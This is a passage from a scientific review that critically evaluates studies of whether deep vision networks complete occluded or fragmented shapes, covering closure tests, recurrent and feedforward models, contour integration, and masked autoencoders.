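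Baker and colleagues also give an example with a real occluder. VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16, correctly labelled a photograph of a lion behind thin cage bars, with a probability of 0.777. Adding four wider black bars to the picture reduced the probability to 0.002 and made "lion" the network's 75th choice. The drop shows how much the network depended on the parts that the wider bars covered, but not whether it had completed the lion behind the thin bars or recognised it from what was visible.

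### Curved corners and irregular outlines

Cherian and Arun gave people and networks a harder test. Two completions fitted each visible contour exactly, but only one continued its general character. For example, a shape with curved corners could have either curved or straight corners behind the occluder.

If an observer represents the likely completions of occluded shapes, differences between the occluded shapes should correlate better with differences between their likely completions than with differences between their unlikely ones.

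Their 2021 conference abstract, *Amodal statistical completion of occluded objects*, gives these correlations:

| Set of shapes | Tested on | Likely completions | Unlikely completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | People | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Curvature | Networks | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Numerosity | People | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Numerosity | Networks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

People's searches fitted the likely completions better in both sets, and by a wider margin in the second. The networks favoured the likely completions only in the curvature set. The 2024 journal article reports the same pattern and concludes that networks extend simple contours but not complex ones, while people also extend global properties of a shape.

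Descriptions of the second set differ between versions. The 2021 abstract describes it as varying the number of edges. In a preprint, Cherian and Arun describe the features as irregular or symmetric, and the journal article contrasts simple shapes with complex ones. The 2021 numbers may therefore not exactly match those from the final experiments.

Human search times vary from trial to trial, which lowers every human correlation, whereas a fixed network gives the same distances each time. The networks' higher correlations in the curvature set therefore don't mean that they complete curves better than people.

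The comparison between likely and unlikely completions also has a weakness, because the networks could produce the same results without completing the shapes at all. If a layer mainly responds to which kinds of corner are present, a fragment with only curved corners will resemble a shape with only curved corners more than a shape with both kinds. This would explain the networks' success with curvature. It would also explain their failure with the second set, if that set varied symmetry as the preprint describes, because symmetry depends on how the corners are arranged, not which kinds are present.

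People's results could also partly reflect the visible fragments, but they fit well with van Lier's drawing experiment, in which students continued an uneven zigzag behind an occluder instead of joining its ends with a smooth curve.

### A model that searches

In the 2026 workshop study *Amodal Completion of Occluded Objects in Deep Neural Networks*, a search model built on VGG-16 performed four human completion tasks directly, so the result does not depend on distances between images.

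The researchers tested two versions of the model. In the purely feedforward version, signals pass through the layers once, from the image to the output. They fine-tuned the other version, which had an extra recurrent layer that feeds its own output back in and so can revise its response over several steps. Neither version completed occluded objects automatically. The researchers conclude that models need better ways to extract and combine information about global structure.

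This makes it less likely that the earlier failure came from using distances as a measure. But the study also relies on VGG-16, so it adds little evidence about other networks. A single recurrent layer is also a limited test of whether feedback helps, because it can only use the features VGG-16 provides.

### Triangles with missing sides

Other experiments seem to show that some classifiers treat separate pieces as a whole. Many of these experiments concern closure, the Gestalt principle that people see an incomplete figure as complete. In 2021, Kim and colleagues reported closure in Inception, a convolutional network trained on photographs. In *Finding Closure* (2024), Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine convolutional networks.

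The experiment compares three kinds of line drawing: a complete triangle, a triangle with the middle of each side missing, and the same three corners each turned to point the wrong way. Closure should make the aligned corners more similar to the complete triangle than the turned corners are. The score is the difference between the two cosine similarities:

closure = similarity(aligned, complete) − similarity(turned, complete)

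The triangles' sides were 116 pixels long, with 3 to 29 pixels visible at each end, so the support ratio (the visible share of an edge) ranged from about 0.05 to 0.5. The stimuli were 32 complete triangles, 192 aligned sets of corners and 768 turned sets, in various positions and orientations and on light or dark backgrounds.

Zhang's group then replaced the corners with notched discs to make Kanizsa triangles. This table summarises both results:

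| Network | Triangle with gaps | Kanizsa triangle |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Closure | Very weak |
| EfficientNet B0 | Closure | Very weak |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | Closure | Very weak |
| ShuffleNet V2 | Closure | Very weak |
| Inception V3 | Closure | None |
| DenseNet-121 | Slight | Very weak |
| AlexNet | Slight | None |
| MobileNet V3 | None | Very weak |
| ResNet-50 | None | None |

In the five networks with clear closure, the score increased by at least 0.003 for each extra pixel of visible edge, so going from 3 pixels to 29 raised it by about 0.08 or more on a scale from −1 to 1. In AlexNet, the same change added less than 0.01. With Kanizsa triangles, the largest reported increase was 0.001 per pixel, or about 0.03 over the whole range.

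The test is better evidence that networks register how the corners are arranged than that they fill in the missing sides. The score rises as more of each edge becomes visible, and people also join edges more strongly when they can see more of each one. But lengthening the edges of aligned corners also draws more of the triangle, until at full length it is complete. A layer that responded only to the visible lines and their arrangement could therefore produce a rising score without representing the missing parts.

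The weak Kanizsa results are also hard to interpret, because the discs take up much more of the picture than thin corners do. A complete outline triangle contains no discs, so its similarity to a Kanizsa figure may depend more on the discs than on any illusory edge. Zhang's group acknowledge that their measure may not be sensitive enough, and that the images still overlapped somewhat even though the group varied the triangles' positions and orientations.

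Some researchers have treated correct classification as evidence of closure. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 study which concluded that AlexNet and GoogLeNet showed closure at up to about 30% occlusion. Performance declined beyond that point. Networks that recognized shapes from partial information, without completing them, would produce the same result. A later study trained networks on complete polygons, tested them on incomplete ones and found no closure.

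### Dots that form a pattern

Biscione and Bowers published a different kind of grouping test in 2023, and Biscione and colleagues later included it in their toolbox. The test starts with two images that each contain one dot, in slightly different places. The experimenter adds an identical dot to both images. The new dot doesn't help distinguish the images by itself, but each image now contains a pair of dots with a particular tilt or spacing. People find the odd image faster with the extra dot because they notice the pattern the dots form together.

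For some patterns, the networks also became more sensitive to the difference, but only in their later layers. People seem to detect such patterns early in visual processing, since they notice the odd one out almost at once. Biscione and Bowers called their evidence mixed. It shows that classifiers can respond to relations between separate elements, which completion would require, but seeing two dots as a slanted pair is much simpler than inferring the hidden side of an object.

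Zhang's group adapted this test for closure by using pieces of squares instead of dots. From all their experiments together, they conclude that VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 show closure and that the other networks vary. DenseNet-121 had shown only a slight effect with the triangles, so its result depends on the test.

### Reconstructing an illusory shape

The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks*, a conference presentation by Kobayashi and Nishida (2026). They recorded a network layer's response to an illusory figure, then searched for an image that would produce the same response. They limited what the search could change in the regions containing the notched discs or similar pieces, so that it could reveal what the layer's activity implied about the rest of the picture.

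Illusory shapes appeared in reconstructions from early layers of several convolutional networks trained to recognise objects. They did not appear with untrained networks or with control images. Networks trained to predict activity in the early human visual cortex also produced blurry but recognisable surfaces.

If a layer recorded the empty region accurately, the region should have stayed empty in the reconstruction, so something in the trained networks responds to the figure as though it contained a shape. But many different images can produce nearly the same activity in a layer, so the method may have found a shape that the layer cannot distinguish from blank space rather than one that the layer adds. The control images make a general flaw in the method less likely. Kobayashi and Nishida conclude that the networks perceive illusory contours much as people do, but the reconstructions cannot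 support that claim without evidence that the networks go on to use these shapes.

### Newer classifiers

Few researchers have tested classifiers newer than VGG-16 on shapes behind a visible occluder. The broadest comparison is by Biscione and colleagues, who tested 15 networks in 2026. Seven were convolutional networks, ranging from ResNet-50 to large models of the more recent ConvNeXt design. Six were vision transformers, including three DeiTs, which are designed to train more efficiently. The other two were FocalNets, which replace attention with a mechanism that gathers information around each patch at several scales. Some networks were trained on ImageNet alone and others on much larger collections of web images.

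Their displays also follow Rensink and Enns, with either the square or the circle in front and the overlap at various angles. The group measured cosine similarity throughout each network to test whether the occluded display was closer to the whole shapes than the notched display was.

In most of the networks, the occluded display was more similar to the whole shape than the comparison display was, at least in the layer where the difference was largest. The main part of the paper describes this as evidence for amodal completion. The appendix is much more cautious, because the difference was tiny and inconsistent and both displays were already very similar to the whole shapes. In the ResNeXt-101 networks, a type of convolutional network, the difference was largest in early layers and then vanished. In the base-size DeiT, it was fairly consistent throughout the network but stayed small.

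The appendix results are more reliable because they do not depend on picking the most favourable layer. The group tested only trained networks, so their results cannot show how much of the effect comes from learning. The newer networks may tend slightly towards completion, but the effect is much weaker than in people. Covering the notch made people's search about five times slower per item.

Tests on other kinds of incomplete pictures have been much larger. For example, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on fragmented pictures of everyday objects.

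### Why the results disagree

VGG-16 failed the test with the square and disc but showed closure with the triangles. The architecture was the same in both studies, so it cannot explain the difference. The choice of layer alone cannot explain it either, because Zhang's group used the last convolutional layer, and in Jacob's test the occlusion index was negative throughout the network.

The difference between the displays is a better explanation. Nothing covers the triangle, so the network only has to respond to the arrangement of three corners. When a disc covers part of a square, the border between them is the disc's edge. A network that treats this border as part of the square's outline will represent a notched square, even if it responds well to aligned edges elsewhere.

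The square-and-disc comparison also has a bias unrelated to completion, because the disc's change of position counts against the occluded square. Zhang's group varied the triangles' orientations and positions to limit any such bias. A weak tendency to complete shapes might therefore show up with the triangles but not with the square and disc.

For both the square and the triangle, continuing the edges gives the same shape as making the whole figure regular, so neither display can show which cue a network follows. Cherian and Arun's second set comes closer to separating the two cues, and the networks showed no preference there.

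The layer examined may matter more for illusory figures. Kobayashi and Nishida found shapes in early layers, while Baker's group examined the final decision and Zhang's group the last stages of processing. All three results could be correct if an early layer represents something like a contour and later layers discard it. The brief early effect in ResNeXt-101 suggests that this can happen with occluded shapes too. The dot patterns, by contrast, appeared only in later layers, so networks do not seem to have one stage that handles every kind of grouping.

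The result also depends on which layer is scored. Jacob's team counted only the last fully connected layer, while Biscione's group based its main results on the layer with the largest effect. The same network could fail under the first rule and pass under the second. The newer networks' apparent success where older ones failed may therefore be due as much to the scoring as to any progress in the networks.

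Differences between architectures are the hardest to judge. Zhang's group measured ResNet-50 after a step that averages each feature over the whole image, which removes most of the information about where the corners are. They measured VGG-16 before any such step. This difference could explain why only VGG-16 showed closure, but they measured MobileNet V3 at its last convolutional layer, as they did VGG-16, and found no closure.

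Among the newer networks, the small effect persisted in the DeiT but faded in ResNeXt-101. The DeiT's transformer design could explain this, but so could the training data. The DeiT trained only on ImageNet, while the ResNeXt networks first trained on around a billion Instagram pictures. Separating the two explanations would require training both designs on the same images.

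## Whether linking fragments needs feedback or scale

To join two edges across a gap, a network has to combine information from both sides. Many vision scientists have argued that this takes feedback, in which later processing revises earlier responses. More recent experiments suggest that a network could instead use feedforward layers whose units cover steadily larger parts of the image, or be trained on a very large dataset.

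### Heavily hidden objects

Recurrent networks send signals back to the same layer or to earlier ones. The argument that people need recurrent processing for occluded objects was based largely on timing.

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018) briefly showed 21 people pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles with only randomly chosen parts visible. People chose the right category 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when about 10% was visible. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

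On some trials, a noise pattern replaced the picture after 25 to 150 milliseconds. Many researchers assume that such a mask interrupts recurrent processing but leaves the first forward pass mostly intact. The mask made people much worse at recognising partial objects when it appeared within 100 milliseconds, but it affected their recognition of whole objects only at the shortest delays. *Beyond core object recognition* also reports that masking impaired recognition only when objects were occluded.

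Further evidence came from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy, which recorded responses that distinguished between categories about 50 milliseconds later for partial objects than for whole ones. Masking also tended to impair recognition more for pictures with later responses, although the correlation was only 0.37.

Tang's group then trained a simple classifier on AlexNet's responses to whole objects and tested it on partial ones. The classifier did worse than people when less than 40% of the object was visible. To improve performance, they connected all the units in one late layer to each other and set the connections so that each whole object produced a stable pattern of activity. When the network received a partial object, its activity moved step by step towards one of these patterns. Accuracy rose to 57%, but feeding in a mask after two steps reduced accuracy to 37%.

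The recurrent model therefore reproduced several features of human performance, but it did so by retrieving stored objects, which is closer to recognizing an object from partial information than to working out a hidden contour. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that feedforward networks cannot do the task. A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a feedforward network with an extra layer for each step. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* makes the more general point that feedforward networks can in principle approximate any such inference, so the practical question is how large they would have to be.

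*Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (2026) compared 23 network designs trained on pictures in which one item of clothing or a bag covered 50% to 75% of another. Recurrent networks did better than feedforward ones with the same number of layers, but a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers beat most of the recurrent networks and nearly matched the best. Accuracy depended mainly on how many transformations the network applied in sequence, whether in separate layers or in repeated steps. It levelled off above about eight transformations.

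The same experiments suggest a more specific use for feedback. Recurrent networks recognised the hidden item better when they had to identify the front item first. Knowing what is in front helps account for the missing parts, which is the "explaining-away" in the title. Feedforward networks also did better when they had to identify the front item at an earlier layer than the hidden one, rather than at a later layer. The order of the two steps therefore seems to matter more than the direction of the connections.

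People may do something similar. In a test, 41 participants identified the hidden item 76.5% of the time when they had just seen the covering item on its own, and 72.5% of the time when they had seen an unrelated one.

So recurrence helps with occluded objects, but a deep enough feedforward network can do without it.

### Illusory squares and predictive coding

Predictive coding is a theory of what feedback does. Each layer generates a prediction of the activity in the layer below, and the errors in these predictions change the activity in both layers. Pang, O'May and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours in a recurrent neural network*, built a small network on this principle. At each step, a layer's activity changes as follows:

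new activity = β × input from below + λ × prediction from above + (1 − β − λ) × current activity − α × error term

The error term pushes the layer towards activity that better predicts the layer below. In most of the experiments β was 0.2 and λ was 0.1. Feedback can produce some activity even where the picture is blank. Suppose a unit gets no input from below because its part of the picture is blank, but the layer above predicts an activity of 1. Without the error term, the unit's activity rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.17, and eventually settles at a third.

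The network first learned to reconstruct small photographs. It then learned to tell squares from sets of four notched discs turned at random. Only in the final test did it receive discs that all faced inwards, as in a Kanizsa square. This table gives the average probability it assigned to "square":

| Network | Discs facing inwards | Discs facing outwards |
|---|---|---|
| Three feedforward networks | 0.002–0.003 | 0.002 |
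| Predictive-coding network, first pass | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Predictive-coding network, after 100 steps | 0.478 | 0.201 |

Setting λ to zero removed the effect, as did training the network only on simple shapes. The second result suggests that the network had learned something about contours from the photographs. Its reconstructions also contained a faint square. With dark discs, for example, the area just inside the illusory edges was about 0.02 brighter than the area just outside, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a real square, the difference was 0.3 to 0.6.

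These results show that feedback and training on photographs are together sufficient for a weak illusory square. Some of the rise in "square" responses was unrelated to the illusion, since the outward-facing discs reached 0.201. The results don't show that networks in general need feedback, because the feedforward networks had only three convolutional layers while the recurrent one ran for 100 steps, a large difference in depth. The recurrent network still showed the illusion when α was set to zero. That setting makes it much like an ordinary feedback network, so the full predictive-coding scheme isn't essential.

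Pang's group added similar feedback to an 11-layer version of VGG. An illusory square also appeared in its reconstructions, but faded after some steps. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception of abutting grating illusory contours* (2025) presents a feedback network for displays in which an illusory edge appears where two sets of offset lines meet, and reports that the network outperforms other models.

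### Finding a path without feedback

In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) gave AlexNet a version of the task in which people look for a path of striped patches in clutter. Each display had 256 patches. In half of the displays, 12 of the patches were tilted to follow a path. The other displays had patches in the same places, but those 12 were tilted at random.

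The researchers trained a readout on each layer to detect whether a path was present, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy never exceeded 60% with an untrained AlexNet and peaked at 68% with one trained on photographs. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the task, accuracy reached 94.3%, though the network had no feedback or connections within layers.

Funke's experiments with closed outlines give good reason to suspect that the network uses a shortcut, and Doshi and colleagues checked for one. They shifted the patches on the path sideways by up to 8 pixels, so that neighbouring patches stayed close together and kept similar tilts but no longer lined up. Accuracy fell almost to chance, so the network was using alignment, as people do.

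To find out what made this possible, the researchers changed the network's receptive fields. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In AlexNet, receptive fields grow from layer to layer and are 195 pixels wide by the fifth convolutional layer. The researchers built four similar networks, called PinholeNets, with much smaller ones. All four still classified photographs fairly well, at worst about 10 percentage points below AlexNet. After fine-tuning from the fifth convolutional layer, they were much worse at finding paths:

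| Network | Receptive field in the fifth layer (pixels) | Accuracy at finding paths |
|---|---|---|
| P11 | 11 | 52.3% |
| P17 | 17 | 57.0% |
| P31 | 31 | 61.8% |
| P33 | 33 | 70.7% |
| AlexNet | 195 | 88.8% |

A copy of AlexNet given half the usual training classified photographs no better than the PinholeNets, yet it found paths 89% of the time. AlexNet's better object recognition therefore does not explain its lead in finding paths.

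A patch was about 16 pixels across, so a unit with an 11-pixel field could not cover a whole one. Doshi and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks from a later layer, where every unit draws on the whole image, but the two smallest PinholeNets gained little ability to find paths. Combining information from the whole image at the end apparently doesn't help much if earlier layers have not already compared neighbouring patches. They propose that early layers pick out short runs of aligned patches, and later layers join these into longer ones while discarding chance alignments.

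### What fine-tuning can show

These results are good evidence that linking separate edges doesn't require feedback. They show what AlexNet's design can do after training on the task, rather than what it learns by classifying photographs. Doshi's group make the same distinction and do not suggest that people learn to link edges through such training.

Newer designs did not do much better without fine-tuning either. The best layer of a ResNet-50 trained on photographs supported 69% accuracy, and the best layer of a vision transformer only 58%. The transformer has access to the whole image from the first layer, so such access is evidently not enough, and the network also has to learn which relations between patches matter.

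Fine-tuning also determined how closely AlexNet matched people. The researchers asked 78 people which display in a pair contained a path, using 1,000 pairs. People did worse as the angle between successive patches increased from 15 to 75 degrees. An AlexNet fine-tuned on a broad range of curves found sharply bent paths more easily than people did, and the strength of its responses had a correlation of only 0.19 with human accuracy on the same pairs.

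The researchers then fine-tuned 16 copies, each on a single angle between 0 and 30 degrees. The copy trained on 20 degrees matched the human data best, with a correlation of 0.77, although they had expected straight paths to give the best match. The reliability of the human data limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.79. Training on 60 or 75 degrees produced negative correlations.

None of the copies were trained on human answers, so the close match is impressive. But the researchers found it by trying many angles, and the experiment does not explain why human vision would favour 20 degrees. It shows that a feedforward network with this preference can behave like people, but it does not show that people's brains work the same way. Doshi and colleagues suggest a combination in which early feedback strengthens responses to edges that are likely to belong together and feedforward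 layers assemble the contour.

They also tested uncrowding, which some researchers had considered beyond feedforward networks. A shape placed around a small target makes the target harder to judge, but adding more copies of that shape can make it easier again, apparently because people group the copies. When its photograph-trained layers were kept fixed, VGG-19 failed whenever surrounding shapes were present. After fine-tuning, about two of every seven successfully trained copies of VGG-19 showed clear uncrowding. AlexNet never learned the task. A network design that can group shapes therefore does not reliably learn to do so, even with the right training.

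### Objects made of fragments

Fine-tuning cannot explain how a network might learn to link edges without specific training, so Lonnqvist's group looked for that ability in existing networks. The first version of their study, *Current DNNs are Unable to Integrate Visual Information Across Object Discontinuities* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2024), tested 16 models on fragmented pictures, and those without extra training performed close to chance. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) expanded the comparison to 1,038 models.

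The pictures showed everyday objects from 12 categories, such as bananas, boots and shovels. The researchers replaced each object's contours with separate pieces, either short line segments that followed the contour or round dots, which they call phosphenes. The pictures had nine levels of detail, from 12% to 100% of the pieces that would fit without overlapping. Fifty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose one of the 12 categories for each picture. Half saw segments and half saw dots.

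People were right 24% of the time at the lowest level and 83% at the highest, compared with 8% for guessing. They were almost perfect on complete outlines and colour photographs.

The researchers tested the models in two ways. For 621 of them, they translated the model's usual ImageNet answers into the 12 categories. Most of these models did little better than chance on the fragments. For all 1,038, they also trained a readout on 120 other fragmented pictures at each level of detail. The table shows accuracy averaged over all conditions, including the complete outlines and colour photographs:

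| Group | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 73% |
| Vision transformers, usual answers | 16% | 36% |
| Vision transformers, trained readout | 34% | 54% |
| ConvNeXt, usual answers | 17% | 36% |
| ConvNeXt, trained readout | 33% | 55% |

Apart from GPT-4o, the best models came close to the average person only with a trained readout. GPT-4o, released in 2024, nearly matched people without one. It was the only full vision-language model in the study, and OpenAI has not published the size of its training set, so its success cannot confirm an effect of scale.

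Among the models with trained readouts, accuracy correlated at 0.81 with the number of training images and at 0.33 with computation per image. The type of network mattered less than either. Models began to approach human accuracy only with about five billion training images.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the number of images, because the largest datasets also differ from ImageNet in content and often in how models train on them. The researchers trained 514 of the models themselves, on datasets of about 500 to about 14 million images, which makes the trend more convincing at the lower end. But the evidence from billions of images comes entirely from models that others built.

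AlexNet learned to link edges from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs and some fine-tuning, so linking edges does not require a huge training set. A network that never trains on fragments may still need one. It is unclear whether scale is enough, because even the best networks needed a trained readout and remained slightly below the human average.

### Why line segments help

People recognised objects made of segments much more often than objects made of dots, and the models did too, but by a smaller margin. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference in accuracy the integration bias. For example, a model that is right on 60% of segment pictures and 50% of dot pictures has a bias of 10 percentage points. Models with larger training sets tended to have a larger bias (a correlation of 0.59), and models with a larger bias did better overall. The researchers conclude that models learn from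 data to integrate contours, and that this ability underlies human-like recognition.

The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion. A segment shows the direction of the edge at its position, which a dot does not, so segments could help a network that never linked one piece to the next. Turning the segments out of line, as in some experiments with paths, would help to show whether a network links the segments or only uses their directions. The relationship between the bias and overall accuracy is also partly a result of how the bias is measured, because a model that is close to chance on both kinds of picture cannot have a large bias.

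Training on fragments gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained copies of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on ordinary photographs and fragmented versions of them. These networks got better at recognising fragments and slightly worse at colour photographs. They also developed a stronger shape bias (a tendency to follow shape when texture suggests another category) than a network that earlier researchers had trained specifically to use shape. The shape-trained network had barely half of people's integration bias.

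Adding complete outlines to the training had much less effect than adding fragments, so removing texture does not explain the result. But dots alone also produced a strong shape bias. The networks may therefore have learned to use the overall arrangement of the pieces, whether or not they follow a contour from one to the next.

In 2026, Herzog and colleagues, from the same group, gave a more cautious account of the fragment experiment. They report that all the networks fell far below people on fragmented pictures, and that some networks integrate contours as people do, but only at coarse scales. They say this ability seems independent of how well a network recognises objects overall, and ask whether recognising contours and recognising objects are separate processes. The two accounts' descriptions of how close the best models came to people are hard to reconcile. The trained readouts may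 explain some of the difference, because the gap between models and people is much larger without them. The later account weakens the claim that contour integration underlies recognition, since networks could recognise the colour photographs perfectly without it.

### From visible pieces to hidden parts

The experiments with paths and fragments don't require a network to represent anything that is missing. In Doshi's displays, every patch on the path is visible, and the network only has to detect that 12 of them line up. People do the same task without seeing a continuous contour between the patches. Lonnqvist's objects have gaps but no occluder, and a network can recognize a banana from a curved row of segments without representing the edge between them. Linking the visible edges of the cross gives only the T on its side, and these experiments don't test whether a network would add the fourth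 arm.

Filling in a hidden part may also require different processing from recognising an object. Thielen and colleagues describe an early neural network, the neocognitron, that could recognise partly hidden patterns after its designers added a layer to suppress the occluder's contours. The designers also added feedback so that it could reconstruct the hidden parts. The later experiments with deep feedforward networks do not show whether reconstruction needs feedback, because those networks only had to name the hidden item.

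One model in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* had to draw the hidden item. It received a separate picture of the item in front, and its image generator had already been trained on whole items. Over five steps, the model produced images that a classifier trained only on whole items could usually recognise. Its performance fell substantially when the hidden item was randomly shifted and rotated, although networks trained only to name hidden items had handled this change well. The researchers had to add separately trained networks that estimated the item's position and angle and undid the shift and rotation.

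## What models trained to fill in missing patches prefer

A masked autoencoder (MAE) fills in the missing parts of an image, so its output shows directly whether it restores the hidden arm of the cross. It learns to do this from ordinary photographs, so researchers can test it on the cross without first training it on crosses. Li and colleagues ran this test, then changed the model's training pictures to see whether its preference changed too.

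### Why masking makes distant patches useful

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) describes the original design, which hides a random 75% of the patches in each training picture. Only the hidden patches count towards the training error, so copying the visible ones does not reduce it. A picture 224 pixels wide and high contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the encoder receives 49 of them. Away from the picture's border, there is about a 31% chance that all four patches bordering a hidden patch are also hidden, in which case the model has to predict it from patches farther away.

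Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, worked out the effect of masking exactly for a simplified MAE, whose encoder and decoder only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. Training minimises

‖X − (1 − m)XAB‖² + m(1 − m)‖GAB‖²

X contains the pixel values of the training pictures, A and B are the weights of the encoder and decoder, and m is the share of patches masked. G reflects how strongly pixels in the same patch vary together. The first term rewards an output that resembles the picture. The second penalizes rebuilding a pixel from others in its own patch, which pushes the model to use other patches. Without masking, m is 0 and the second term vanishes, leaving an ordinary autoencoder that rebuilds each pixel mostly from its close neighbours.

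On small photographs, the simplified model drew on more distant pixels as the masking or the patch size increased. But on chains of 32 values in which neighbours tended to match, Bisulco's group found that the model gave most weight to the values at the edges of each patch, because those best predict the next patch. Masking can therefore lead a model to learn both edge continuation and longer-range regularities, but it doesn't determine which the model will follow when completing the cross.

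### Changing distant parts of the picture

Li and colleagues tested whether distant parts matter by changing them while keeping everything near the gap the same. In one set of displays, dots formed a left-right symmetric pattern, and the gap hid one dot. The researchers moved its mirror partner up or down by 6 or 12 pixels (a dot was 12 pixels wide). In the examples they show, the dot that the model drew moved with the partner. The drawn dot became fainter when they removed the partner or disrupted the symmetry of the surrounding dots.

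The model drew a fainter dot when the surrounding pattern was disrupted, which suggests that it responds to more than the matching dot on the other side. A model could produce the first result just by drawing a dot level with that one, but then disrupting the surrounding pattern would have no effect.

In another set, short segments formed a contour and the gap hid one of them. The two segments beside the gap stayed fixed while five distant ones were rotated about their centres by 15, 30, 45 or 90 degrees. When all the segments were aligned, the model drew a fairly clear piece of contour in the gap. Several rotations made it weaker or more diffuse. Relatability would predict the same completion every time, since it depends only on the edges at the gap.

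Breaks in the outline far from the gap had less consistent effects. The researchers made as many as 12 breaks in an irregular contour, leaving a 96-pixel gap and its surroundings unchanged. The model kept drawing the missing stretch, and the examples show no steady decline as breaks were added. Edges near the gap can apparently help the model complete the contour even when the rest of it is broken.

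So nearby edges do not fully determine what the model draws. It is harder to say how much the distant parts contribute, because Li's team present these results as example pictures, without average scores. Symmetry and edge continuation do not favor different completions in any of these displays.

### The cross and the lobed circle

To test local and global cues against each other, Li and colleagues redrew two figures from Carrigan's experiments, the cross and the circle with rounded lobes. In each, the gap covers the place where another arm or lobe would complete the symmetry. On the lobed circle, the local completion is a smooth curve instead. They made 72 versions of each figure by combining three sizes, three mask widths, four rotations and two contrasts (dark on light and light on dark).

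On the cross, the original MAE clearly favoured the fourth arm. On the lobed circle it also favoured the global answer, but only slightly, with an average error of 0.0504 against it and 0.0735 against the local one. Both errors had standard deviations above 0.05 across the 72 versions, so the model may have drawn the local shape in quite a few of them, though the averages do not show how many.

### Training on scrambled pictures

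If the model restores the arm because it learned how real objects are organised, training it on images without that organisation should weaken this tendency. Li's team trained the model on texforms, synthetic images that keep some of a photograph's texture and coarse form but disrupt its objects.

They made the texforms with a method from Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*. A program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the picture produces the same Gram matrices as the photograph in several layers of a VGG network. To compute a layer's Gram matrix, the program multiplies the responses of each pair of features at every position and adds up the products. If one feature has responses of 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions and another has 1, 0, 0, 1, their entry in the matrix is 1, and it stays 1 if both sets of responses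 are rearranged in the same way. The matrix therefore records how often features occur together but not where, so a texform of an owl can have the right feathers and eyes in the wrong places.

Li and colleagues took two copies of the original MAE and trained each for another 500 passes through 100,000 images. One copy received photographs and the other received texforms of the same photographs. The photographs act as a control, since extra training of any kind could change the model. This table shows the average errors, where the lower number in each row indicates the preferred completion:

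| Figure | Model | Error against local answer | Error against global answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Original | 0.2245 | 0.0496 |
| Cross | More photographs | 0.2690 | 0.0731 |
| Cross | Texforms | 0.0074 | 0.2468 |
| Lobed circle | Original | 0.0735 | 0.0504 |
| Lobed circle | More photographs | 0.0617 | 0.0666 |
| Lobed circle | Texforms | 0.0218 | 0.1224 |

Texform training reversed the preference on the cross, and the output matched the local answer almost exactly. The training also clearly shifted completion of the lobed circle towards the local answer. The control was necessary because extra photographs alone removed the slight global preference on the lobed circle.

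The direction of the change makes sense because distant patches in a texform reveal little about what belongs in a gap, while an edge in one patch can still continue into the next. Bisulco and colleagues likewise conclude that MAEs adapt to the distance over which parts of their training images are related.

But the low error on the cross does not prove that the model was continuing an edge. Where the two answers disagree, the local answer is background, so a model that had become less likely to draw anything in a gap would also score well there. Another of Li's experiments gives some reason to suspect this. It tested both retrained copies on Kanizsa squares whose sides were straight, bent inwards or bent outwards, with the gaps between the notched discs withheld. The visible edges in these figures indicate the missing ones, so a model that had shifted towards edge continuation should do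 well. But the texform model did worse than the model trained on more photographs. Its average F1 score was 0.263, compared with 0.516, and its edges were less than a third as strong.

The difference depended on the curve. For one disc size, the researchers give the share of the expected contour that had a detected edge within two pixels:

| Side of the square | More photographs | Texforms |
|---|---|---|
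| Strongly concave | 1.000 | 0.545 |
| Slightly concave | 0.767 | 0.562 |
| Straight | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slightly convex | 1.000 | 0.642 |
| Strongly convex | 1.000 | 0.312 |

These edge scores don't account for extra edges, and the model trained on photographs drew several in the strongly concave figure. Still, the texform model could evidently complete a straight side, as local completion of the cross requires. It may therefore have drawn the cross's straight edge properly but become worse at drawing curves. Applying the same scores to the cross and the lobed circle would show whether the texform model continued their edges or left the gap mostly blank.

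The standard deviations for these errors and edge scores describe variation between figures. They don't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated, because Li's team trained only one copy of the model on each set of images. Chance differences in training are unlikely to explain the reversal on the cross, which is very large, but they could easily explain the small shift on the lobed circle with more training photographs.

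Both copies started from a model that already favoured the fourth arm. The experiment shows that 500 passes through scrambled images can override this preference, and that the same amount of training on photographs does not. It doesn't show that photographs created the preference. Testing that would mean training one model from scratch on photographs and another on texforms.

### People and models on the same two figures

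Li's study had no human participants, and Carrigan's results can't substitute for human data because they measure something different. Carrigan's team told people which completion to use and measured how precisely they placed its edge, whereas Li's errors measure which shape the model's output resembles. A model could strongly prefer the fourth arm and still place its end imprecisely, as people in the global group did. To compare the model with people, researchers could locate the end of the arm in each of the 72 reconstructions and measure how far it is from the correct position.

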